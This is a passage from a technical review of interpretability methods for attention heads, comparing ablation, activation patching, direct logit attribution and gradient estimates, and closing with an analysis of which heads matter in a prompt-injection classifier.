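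In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested whether raising heads' induction scores makes those heads more important. They trained models on ordinary text, with or without short, repeated random sequences, and then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. The table shows the resulting percentage change in accuracy on tasks with examples. The last column is this change minus the effect of removing the same number of random heads.

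| Model size and training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion, ordinary | −22.6 | +17.0 | −39.6 |
| 0.13 billion, with repeats | −4.9 | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| 0.5 billion, ordinary | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| 0.5 billion, with repeats | −10.3 | +3.8 | −14.1 |
| 1 billion, ordinary | −19.5 | −4.0 | −15.5 |
| 1 billion, with repeats | −14.5 | −2.6 | −11.9 |

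Sabry and Belz conclude that the repeated sequences strengthen the induction pattern without making the heads more necessary, since removing the heads always did the most damage in models trained only on ordinary text. But after subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the order reverses at 0.5 billion parameters. The random ablations are also noisy, and one improved accuracy by 17%. At one billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text had the earlier and higher peaks in induction score, so the score and the ablation agree there.

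The selection also includes many heads that barely show the pattern. The smallest model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so removing at least one head per layer means removing at least 12. Of the 12 selected in the model trained on ordinary text, only three had a positive score. Part of the measured effect may come from heads that researchers would not normally call induction heads.

The models of Kapl and colleagues separate score from effect more clearly. One, the looped model, runs the same block of eight layers twice during each prediction. Its strongest induction heads ended training with about the same average score as those of the standard model. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, accuracy on prompts with examples fell further in the looped model than in the standard one.

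## When two interventions on the same head disagree

The measured causal effect of a head depends on what replaces the head's output, which routes the change can take through the model, which other heads the researcher alters at the same time, and how the researcher scores the model's answer. Two researchers can therefore ablate the same head on the same sentences and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

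### What each substitute removes

A head's output on an IOI sentence may have three parts. One is the same on almost any text, one is common to all IOI sentences (such as the fact that a name occurs twice), and one is specific to the sentence (such as which name it is). The usual substitutes for this output remove different parts of it.

| Substitute for the head's output | Constant part | That a name is repeated | Which name |
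|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Average over IOI sentences | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Average over sentences with three random names | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Output on one sentence with three random names | Kept | Removed | Replaced by another name |

Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because later components may rely on the constant part of a head's output. But mean ablation keeps that part, which can hide what the head does. If a head only signaled that a name comes next, mean ablation over either set of sentences would not reveal this.

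Substitutes can also put a model in a state that no text would produce. In an invented example, a head writes a vector of length x in some direction, where x is 5 when Mary comes first in the sentence and 3 when John does. The two cases are equally common, and later layers add |x − 4| to the logit difference.

| Substitute | x | Later layers add | Cost of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 or 5 | 1 | – |
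| Zero | 0 | 4 | −3 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 3 or 5 | 1 | 0 |

Zero ablation suggests that the head harms the answer, mean ablation that it helps, and resample ablation that it makes no difference. But the head never writes 0 or 4, so the first two results show how later layers respond to inputs they don't normally get. Resample ablation shows that the answer doesn't depend on which of its two usual outputs the head writes.

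Resample ablation can still create an abnormal state. The inserted output is normal for the head but may conflict with the rest of the model's activations. For instance, the head's output might encode that John comes first while every other component's output encodes that Mary does.

### Successor heads under two kinds of ablation

Gould and colleagues compared mean and resample ablation on head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B, their main example of a successor head. They ran the model on 128 passages of ordinary text and looked at the tokens where ablating the head raised the loss. The table shows how much of that increase came from succession, such as continuing "14" with "15".

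| Effect measured | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

These shares vary by at most about five percentage points with the choice of substitute, but by a factor of almost six with the choice of route. A researcher who measured only the indirect effect with mean ablation would find that copying (9%) and cases where the answer is merely greater than an earlier number or word in a sequence (12%) contribute more than succession, and would probably name the head differently.

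Gould and colleagues take the low indirect shares as some evidence that later components matter little for succession. But these figures are shares of each effect, not sizes, so a small share of a large effect could still be substantial. They also did not test zero ablation, so the agreement is only between two substitutes that both preserve the head's constant output.

### Heads that matter only together

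The effect of ablating one head also depends on which others are present. Suppose head A or head B can supply 2 points of logit difference, and having both adds nothing more. Either head is enough, so ablating A removes the 2 points only if B is already ablated. In a second model, a later component supplies the 2 points only if it receives signals from both heads. Both heads are needed, so ablating A removes the 2 points only if B is still present.

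| Intervention | Change if the model needs A or B | Change if the model needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | −2 |
| Remove B | 0 | −2 |
| Remove both | −2 | −2 |
| Start with both removed and restore A | +2 | 0 |

Removing heads one at a time misses both heads in the first model. In the second, it credits each head with the full 2 points, so the individual effects add up to twice the joint effect. Restoring heads one at a time in a run where both are missing, by contrast, detects redundant heads but misses heads that work only in combination.

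Averaging a head's effect over both states of the other head gives a sensible share of the credit but doesn't show whether the two heads are redundant or cooperating. In the first model, A contributes 0 when B is present and 2 when B is missing, an average of 1. In the second, A contributes 2 when B is present and 0 when B is missing, which also averages 1.

Redundant heads are the simplest case of the self-repair described earlier. Wang and colleagues report a similar result for MLPs. GPT-2 small still did well on IOI when they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but could not do the task when they ablated all 11 later MLP layers together. This is weaker evidence of redundancy than the invented example, because the failure could also come from many small losses adding up, or from the ablation taking the model far from its normal state.

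Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three.

### Ablating many heads at once in vision-language models

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They used 200 photographs in which the model correctly named the main object. To ablate a head, they replaced the keys and values it reads from the image with averages, so the head could still move information between words.

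Ablating single heads revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. Kim and colleagues therefore ablated many random sets of heads and fitted a linear model that predicts the answer's logit from which heads are intact. Each head's coefficient estimates its contribution. Across ten models, these predictions explained an average of over 77% of the variance in the logit.

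The good fit doesn't rule out redundancy. A linear model fitted to the four possible states of the invented pair explains two thirds of the variance and gives each head a coefficient of 1, whether A or B alone is enough or both are needed.

In another, more informative test, Kim and colleagues ranked the heads by coefficient and counted how many they had to keep, with all others ablated, to preserve 80% of the logit. They also counted how many they had to remove from the intact model to reduce the logit below 20%. If the heads' effects added up, the two numbers would be the same, because removing heads worth 80% would leave 20%. The number they had to remove was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. This is good evidence that other heads can make up for the ones removed, which the small individual effects alone would not show.

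The ranking also needed fewer heads than rankings by attention to the image or by single-head ablation. A head's contribution was not necessarily related to how much it attended to the image.

### How patching part of an activation can mislead

A single head or layer can carry several pieces of information, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction of its activation. If v is a direction of length one, patching from input A into input B gives:

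patched activation = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They illustrate this with a small network that copies its input x to its output, using three hidden units:

- Unit 1 equals x, but nothing reads it, so it is disconnected from the output.
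- Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would add twice its value. It is dormant.
- Unit 3 equals x, and the output adds its value.

Only unit 3 carries the signal. Take the plane formed by the other two units, and patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations are (5, 0) and (1, 0), so they differ by (4, 0). The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (2, 2), and the patched activation is:

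(1, 0) + (2, 2) = (3, 2)

Unit 2 now contributes 2 × 2 to the output and unit 3 contributes 1, for a total of 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the patch didn't change unit 3, which carries the input to the output. The patch takes its variation from the disconnected unit but affects the output through the dormant one. Patching both units completely would insert (5, 0) and leave the output at 1.

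Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern on IOI. They examined the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which sits between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. It has 3,072 hidden dimensions but writes to a residual stream of only 768, so at least 2,304 of the hidden dimensions cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have the desired effect when patched, to look for a direction that carries the position of the names. They then patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names.

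| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: trained direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

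Replacing only the component along the trained MLP direction removes 46.7% of the logit difference, but replacing the whole activation slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output is removed. In the residual stream after layer 8, the trained direction still works when the part that doesn't affect the Name Movers' queries is removed. A researcher who saw only the 46.7% might wrongly conclude that the MLP passes on the S-Inhibition Heads' signal, which actually bypasses it.

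Another possible explanation of the MLP result is that the layer contains two signals about name position that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, partly because they found even stronger directions of this kind after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which everything written at that position has to pass through.

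### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the result reflects how networks spread information across dimensions. Activations usually vary in some directions that later components ignore, so even a direction that faithfully represents a feature can have a disconnected part.

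The main example is unit 3 in the small network. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with only this part changes it to 1.8. Unit 3 would therefore fail the test, even though it is the only unit that carries the signal.

This depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define their patches with vectors of length one, and the reply notes that their code rescales the parts accordingly. Rescaling restores the full output of 5, although the reply claims it makes the problem worse. It also restores the full output for the misleading diagonal, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. The network has a single output, so only one direction can affect it. The IOI test avoids this limitation because the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, and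 there the two trained directions gave very different results.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also object to using logit difference as the metric, because it can fall by a large fraction when nothing important changes. If the probability of one of two names drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves. They instead count how often a patch changes the prediction as intended, and regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Their warning about logit difference is fair in general, but on IOI GPT-2 small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and a fall of 46.7% in logit difference would reduce them to roughly 6.5 to 1.

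Counting changed predictions can mislead in the other direction. Suppose patching any one of three heads lowers a logit difference of 3.5 by 1.5. Patching one head leaves 2.0, patching two leaves 0.5, and patching all three leaves −1.0, which changes the answer. The effects are additive, but the heads seem to matter only together if we count changed predictions.

This complicates another result in the reply, where Wu, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find the name-position signal in layer 8. Patching the output of the whole attention layer changed the prediction in about 48% of cases. Patching any single head changed it in 0% of cases, and patching heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it in less than 20%. They conclude that the information is spread across heads and may emerge only when several are combined. This looks like a case where the model needs the heads together. But Wang and colleagues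 found that either 8.6 or 8.10 alone raised the logit difference in their reduced model, so part of the pattern may come from counting changed predictions instead of measuring the logit difference.

### Corruption method and metric

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such choices affect the search for the IOI heads. They corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary", which gives a valid sentence with the opposite answer, or by adding strong random noise to the token's vector. They then restored one head at a time to its output from the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table gives the results when they measured the probability of the correct name.

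| Group | Heads in the group | Detected with "Mary" | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative Name Movers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither version found most of the Name Movers, which path patching identifies easily. With noise, head 0.10 appeared to harm the answer, although Wang and colleagues found it helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely destroys this head's usual attention to the first "John". They suspect noise takes the model outside the range of inputs it can handle, but call their evidence tentative.

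The two interventions can also disagree about MLP layers. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak effect of the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words. Noise does not always exaggerate the peak, since replaced words gave the sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

The metric matters because probabilities can't fall below zero. Suppose the corrupted run gives the correct name a probability of 0.02. Restoring a head that adds 2 to its logit, with the other logits unchanged, raises this to 0.13, while restoring one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.003. The two effects are equally large in logits, but the first is more than six times as large in probability. This fits Zhang and Nanda's results with "Mary" as the replacement, where they detected both negative heads using logit difference but only one using probability. They recommend replacing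 words and measuring logit differences.

Tests of whole circuits have similar problems. A circuit is a set of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour, and its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's performance when everything else is ablated. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation. They argue that the ablation determines what task the circuit has to perform. On IOI, for example, replacing ablated outputs with their averages over IOI sentences would already supply the information that a name is repeated, so the heads that detect this could seem unnecessary.

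### When gradients miss a head

Patching thousands of connections one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. If a is a head's normal output, a′ its substitute and Y the logit difference, then:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every connection in a model this way, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is accurate if Y changes at a constant rate as a moves to a′, but with attention the rate often varies because softmax saturates.

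In the earlier example, a head adds 4 to the logit difference if it attends only to "Mary" and subtracts 4 if it attends only to "John". Suppose a steering head lowers the score for "John" by 6. The later head then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.998 and contributes 3.98, and ablating the steering head removes all of that contribution. But near the normal run, a small change in the score barely affects the weights. The gradient there is about 0.02 per unit, so the estimated effect is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, and a ranking by gradient could easily omit the steering head. With the steering head already ablated, the gradient is 2 per unit, which gives an estimate of 12, about three times the true effect.

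A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. In the example, four evenly spaced points starting from the normal run give an estimate of 2.49, and more points bring it closer to 3.98. But Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that EAP-IG can still rank components in the wrong order. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, even if most of that change happens in a few of the steps.

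A made-up example with two components shows the error. As the input moves from one sentence to the other, both components' activations rise from 0 to 1. The first component's activation, a, rises evenly and adds 0.8a to the score, so patching it changes the score by 0.8. The second component's activation is a = α³, where α is the fraction of the way between the inputs, so it changes mostly near the end. It adds a² to the score, so patching it changes the score by 1. EAP-IG assigns the first component 0.8 but the second only 0.5, because it gives the early steps, where the second component's gradient is small, as much weight as the late ones.

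Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, which gives 0.8 and 1. They prove that this method ranks components correctly by the size of their patching effect when those effects are additive. The proof doesn't cover redundant heads. For those, even an exact single-head patch is a poor guide, so a better approximation of it would not help.

### How much the discovered circuits vary

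Automated searches can also give different results when the researcher changes only the settings or the examples. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed how an EAP-IG search on a Llama model combines scores across examples and what it substitutes for the removed activations. On the task of completing a pair of years, the overlap with the typical circuit fell to 0.086. For two circuits of 100 connections each, that would mean about 16 in common. Both settings changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

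Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that wording can matter just as much. They identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement. The sentences fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. Circuits also differed by template on IOI and the task with years, and in Pythia-160M. Averaging a head's effect over all templates can therefore give a moderate score to a head that is essential in some sentences and irrelevant in others.

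*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem by mixing examples of two tasks that a model handles through different mechanisms. Existing methods returned a single circuit for the mixture. The paper proposes grouping the examples by mechanism before searching for circuits.

Some variation comes from how the score is calculated rather than from the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measure a circuit's error as |1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect)|, where the effect is how much the output changes between two contrasting inputs. If the full model's effect is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.72, the error is 0.1. If the full model's effect is 0.02 and the circuit's is 0.10, the error is 4, although the difference is 0.08 in both cases. They found that the extreme scores on individual sentences come largely from dividing by a small full-model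 effect, and do not mean that the circuit has failed on those sentences.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods can find structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. For example, if two heads are redundant, one search may select the first and another the second. The results would then differ on which head matters, even though the model's mechanism is the same.

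## How to interpret a disagreement

When the attention pattern, DLA and ablation disagree about a head, a researcher could trust one and ignore the others. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which measurement to trust, first debating attention weights in older kinds of model and later ablation.

### The debate over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights mostly fail to explain a model's predictions. They studied mainly BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and the model bases its answer on the average.

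"Attention is not Explanation" compared each word's attention weight with other measures of its importance, such as the gradient of the output with respect to that word. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks.

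Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but they found weights that shifted the attention to "was" and left the prediction the same. Randomly shuffling the weights in this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, shuffling changed the prediction a lot when hospital notes indicated diabetes, probably because a few words decide the answer.

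Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the problem, since its vector for one word can contain information from the whole text. If sⱼ is the score the model would give if it attended only to word j, then its score with attention weights aⱼ is Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ. If every sⱼ is 3, any weights that sum to one give a score of 3, so the attention map doesn't affect the prediction. The later layers of a transformer also mix information between positions, so the same can happen there.

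Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights. Jain and Wallace overrode it separately for each text and didn't show that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

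"Attention is not not Explanation" tested how much models need learned attention by training versions that attend equally to every word. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news topic task. A task that doesn't need learned attention can't show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

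Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, but on most datasets they could not move attention as far from the original as Jain and Wallace's altered weights without changing the predictions. They then gave each model's attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere. The original weights therefore pick out informative words.

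But the adversarial model itself scored 0.905 on the same reviews, compared with 0.902 for the original model. A model can evidently predict well even when its attention map is a poor guide to the informative words, which supports Jain and Wallace's warning. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the kind a researcher wants: a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. They did not show that attention is faithful.

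Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from text classifiers and rescaled the remaining ones. Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in one type of model, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. They also ranked the weights by attention or by gradient and removed them in order of importance until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking was more often the one that needed fewer removals.

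*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate relied mainly on experiments. Those experiments asked which words matter in models with one or two attention layers, so they don't directly settle which heads matter in a transformer. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several later attempts to make attention a better measure, including Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for the length of the value vectors.

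Attention can also fail to separate successes from failures in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared cases where a model obeyed or broke an instruction not to use a certain word. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the model gave the forbidden word 1.2% of its attention when it obeyed and 1.1% when it failed. It gave "Do not" 0.6% in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads whose attention differs.

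### Whether ablation should decide

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) call head ablation the strongest available method for validating explanations of a model's mechanisms. They argue that attention maps and gradients reveal only correlations, while removing a head is an experiment, so if performance falls, the head must have contributed. They present this as the outcome of the earlier debate, but the older papers do not support much of that account.

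According to Kadem and Zheng, Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that head ablation can validate attention as an explanation. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's models had a single attention layer without separate heads, and none of their four tests ablates a head. Kadem and Zheng also credit Serrano and Smith with finding a correlation of 0.28 between gradient scores and ablation rankings across BERT's heads. But Serrano and Smith studied text classifiers other than BERT, and they list multi-head attention among the variants they did not explore.

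They also write that Jacovi and Goldberg established that head ablation uniquely satisfies the criteria for faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which its authors describe as an opinion piece, sorts existing evaluation methods by three underlying assumptions and proposes that researchers treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The paper argues about how to evaluate methods, so it is not evidence that head ablation meets the criteria.

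Kadem and Zheng wrongly describe head 9.9 in GPT-2 small as a suppression head whose removal improved accuracy by 12 percentage points on certain inputs. Head 9.9 is one of the Name Movers, which raise the correct name's logit. GPT-2 small already prefers that name in 99.3% of ordinary IOI sentences, so its accuracy on them could not rise by 12 points.

The other error concerns translation models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) report in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* that the most important heads often had interpretable roles and that their pruning method removed specialised heads last. Kadem and Zheng instead emphasise that heads with clear patterns were often dispensable. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Those 38 heads are 79% of the encoder's heads, not 79% of the model, as Kadem and Zheng describe them.

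These mistakes don't refute the case for ablation, whose weak point is its definition of faithfulness. Kadem and Zheng call an explanation faithful if removing the components it identifies as important damages performance in proportion. Since this definition uses ablation as the test, ablation can't fail it. By the same definition, DLA is wrong about any head with a backup, even if it correctly measures what that head contributes in the normal run.

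Kadem and Zheng warn that ablation can mislead by pushing activations outside their normal range, disrupting several functions of one head at once, or triggering backup heads. The ranking of heads can also change with the metric and the dataset. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found that a large percentage of heads can be removed from trained models with little loss in performance, and that some layers work with a single head. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore miss redundant ones.

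If replacing the head's output with a suitable substitute has a large effect, that is good evidence that the model's answer depends on the head, but a small effect is much weaker evidence that the head does nothing. The right measurement depends on the question. Ablation suits someone who wants to delete the head, and DLA suits someone who wants to know how much the head directly changes the answer's logit in the normal run. Neither shows where the head's information comes from. Finding that requires both the attention weights and the value vectors.

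### A case where the measurements agree

The Sudoku model from *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* is a useful baseline. It has eight layers with eight heads each and correctly completes 97.5% of unseen puzzles. Each token stands for one placement, such as a 5 in the top left cell. No digit may appear twice in a row, column or 3×3 box, so the model can rule out many placements by checking which digits are already there.

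Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three, and their direct logit attribution is negative for the digits already used there. To test this, the researchers mean-ablated three heads at the token that ends the list of clues, using averages over 1,280 other puzzles. They measured the change in the logits of illegal placements in the region each head reads from and in a control region of the same type.

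| Head | Region it reads from | Change in that region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

All three measurements indicate that these heads rule out digits already used in a particular region. The control is needed because an ablation that disturbed the whole model might increase the number of illegal placements everywhere.

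The measurements agree on which placements each head affects and in which direction, but the comparison doesn't cover the size of the effect. If a head directly lowered an illegal placement by 3 and other components made up for half of that after its removal, the table would look much the same. The paper also doesn't fully explain how the heads select their regions, so its account of what they write is more complete than its account of where they attend.

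### Common disagreements and their causes

The table lists combinations of readings that differ from this baseline, with their likely causes, a test that can tell the causes apart, and a known case.

| Readings | Likely causes | Test | Known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attention, small write | The token has a short value vector, or several tokens' contributions cancel | Compare the length of each token's contribution with the length of their sum | The first token in Llama-3.1-8B gets 71% of the attention and supplies 14% of the output |
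| Strong attention, large total effect, little DLA | The head changes where later heads attend, or supplies information that they move or transform | Path-patch into later heads' queries, keys and values separately | Removing the S-Inhibition Heads cuts the reduced IOI model's logit difference from 3.1 to 0.24 |
| Strong attention, large DLA, little ablation effect | Backup, erasure or the final normalisation | Compare later components' direct effects before and after ablation, with σ fixed | Ablating all three Name Movers lowers the logit difference by 5% |
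| Large DLA that ignores the input | A fixed preference between tokens, which later heads may also erase | Feed the head unrelated texts, then trace how much of its output survives | L0H2 in GELU-4L favours "bottom" over "top" on any text |
| Negative DLA | Copy suppression, erasure of an earlier write, or a head that works against the answer for another reason | Change the earlier prediction or write without changing the text, and see whether the head responds | Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the right name on IOI but improves predictions on ordinary text |
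| No recognisable pattern, large effect | Many small weights, loose matching, or information that an earlier head moved to an unexpected token | Split the output by position, then patch what earlier heads wrote at the main positions | Some function-vector heads in GPT-J lack the induction pattern on repeated text |
| Large patching effect, no other sign | The patch activates a path the model doesn't normally use, or the head works only together with others | Patch the whole activation, then remove the part of the direction that later components can't read | Patching one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 small removes 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the whole layer removes none |

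More than one cause can apply to the same head, as backup and reduced suppression do for the Name Movers. A head can also belong in different rows for different tasks, because its attention pattern and direct effect both depend on the input.

### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests should come first, partly because their results affect how to interpret the later ones.

1. **Match the measurements.** Use the same prompts, position and pair of answers for DLA and ablation, and look at individual examples as well as averages. If the disagreement disappears, it came from comparing different quantities.
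2. **Split the output by source position.** This needs only activations from the normal run. If one relevant token supplies most of the output, the head is neither resting on a sink nor adding up many small contributions. If an irrelevant-looking token supplies it, an earlier head may have written something there.
3. **Subtract the head's average output and recalculate DLA.** A value near zero means that the original DLA came from a fixed preference. If the value stays large, a fixed preference can't be the main explanation.
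4. **Repeat the ablation with another substitute.** An effect that appears only with zero ablation probably comes from losing the head's constant output or from an abnormal state. If the effect came from patching a single direction, patch the whole activation too.
5. **Compare the total effect with the direct effect, holding σ fixed.** If they now match, normalisation caused the gap. If the total effect is larger, path patching can find the route. If it is smaller, the later components' direct effects before and after the ablation separate backup from erasure.
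6. **Ablate the head together with possible backups or partners.** If the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, these heads are probably not redundant with one another.

In an invented example, a head gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.8 and has a DLA of 1.2, but mean ablation lowers the logit difference by only 0.3. "Mary" contributes 1.15 of the DLA, so the attention pattern is a good guide to what the head reads. The head's average output has a DLA of 0.1, so the other 1.1 depends on the prompt. Resample ablation also lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, so the result doesn't depend on using an average.

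With σ fixed, the cost of mean ablation rises to 0.4, so normalisation was hiding 0.1. Later components must account for the other 0.7. One head's contribution rises from 0 to 0.3 after the ablation, while another's rises from −0.5 to −0.1. The first is a backup. The second was cancelling 0.4 of the original head's output and has stopped. This explains the whole gap:

1.1 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

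In the normal run, the head's net prompt-dependent contribution is therefore 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, although the model loses only 0.3 without the head. A researcher who stopped after the first ablation would have underestimated this contribution by more than half.

A negative result supports a narrower conclusion than a positive one. If patching a head's route into one later head's queries changes nothing, this rules out that route on those inputs, provided the substitute removes the relevant information. The head may still act through several other heads that can each replace the others. Patching all of those routes at once would test that possibility.

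### Combined scores

Merging several measurements into one score would save much of this work, but attention added little in an early version that Serrano and Smith tried. They ranked items by attention weight multiplied by gradient. Removing items in that order often changed the model's decision with slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone, but the gradient alone came close and was far better than attention alone.

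Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) propose a score for whole heads. They studied a classifier based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, that detects prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions. Their score is:

S = Δ × C × α

Δ is the head's direct push towards "injection" and away from "benign", calculated as in DLA but without normalisation. C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share among all attention layers. Both shares measure how close a component's output is to the total that includes it.

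Unlike a source position's share of DLA, the product of Δ, C and α is not an exact part of the head's direct effect. This score also counts the size of a head's output roughly twice. If a small output doubles in length, Δ doubles and C roughly doubles, so the score roughly quadruples. A head that acts only by influencing other heads has a Δ of zero, so it scores zero however large its share.

A combined score can also hide the disagreement that needs explaining. A head with a direct push of 2 and a combined share of 0.05 scores 0.1, as does a head with a push of 0.2 and a share of 0.5. The first head's output is small but points strongly towards one answer, while the second's is large but mostly about something else, perhaps for later heads to use.

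Bouger and colleagues tested their score on 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. They selected six heads by the full score, six by Δ alone and six by C alone, once for attacks the classifier correctly detected and once for benign prompts it correctly passed. They then ablated each set. A negative number in the table means the classifier got more prompts right after the ablation.

| Prompts used to choose heads | Criterion | Fall in F1 | Fewer attacks detected | Fewer benign prompts passed |
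|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Detected attacks | Direct push (Δ) | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Detected attacks | Share (C) | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Passed benign prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Passed benign prompts | Direct push (Δ) | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| Passed benign prompts | Share (C) | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

Combining the measures led to the largest fall in performance only when heads were chosen on detected attacks, though Bouger and colleagues state this conclusion without that limit. When heads were chosen on benign prompts, removing those selected by direct attribution alone lowered F1 more.

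None of the three criteria found heads that the classifier clearly needs to recognise benign prompts, the type of prompt used to choose the heads. Removing the heads chosen by the combined score made the classifier pass 9 fewer benign prompts out of about 20,000. Removing those chosen by share alone made it pass 8 fewer, and removing those chosen by direct push made it pass 47 more. On these prompts, the combined score did better than direct push, but its effect was tiny and almost the same as that of share alone.

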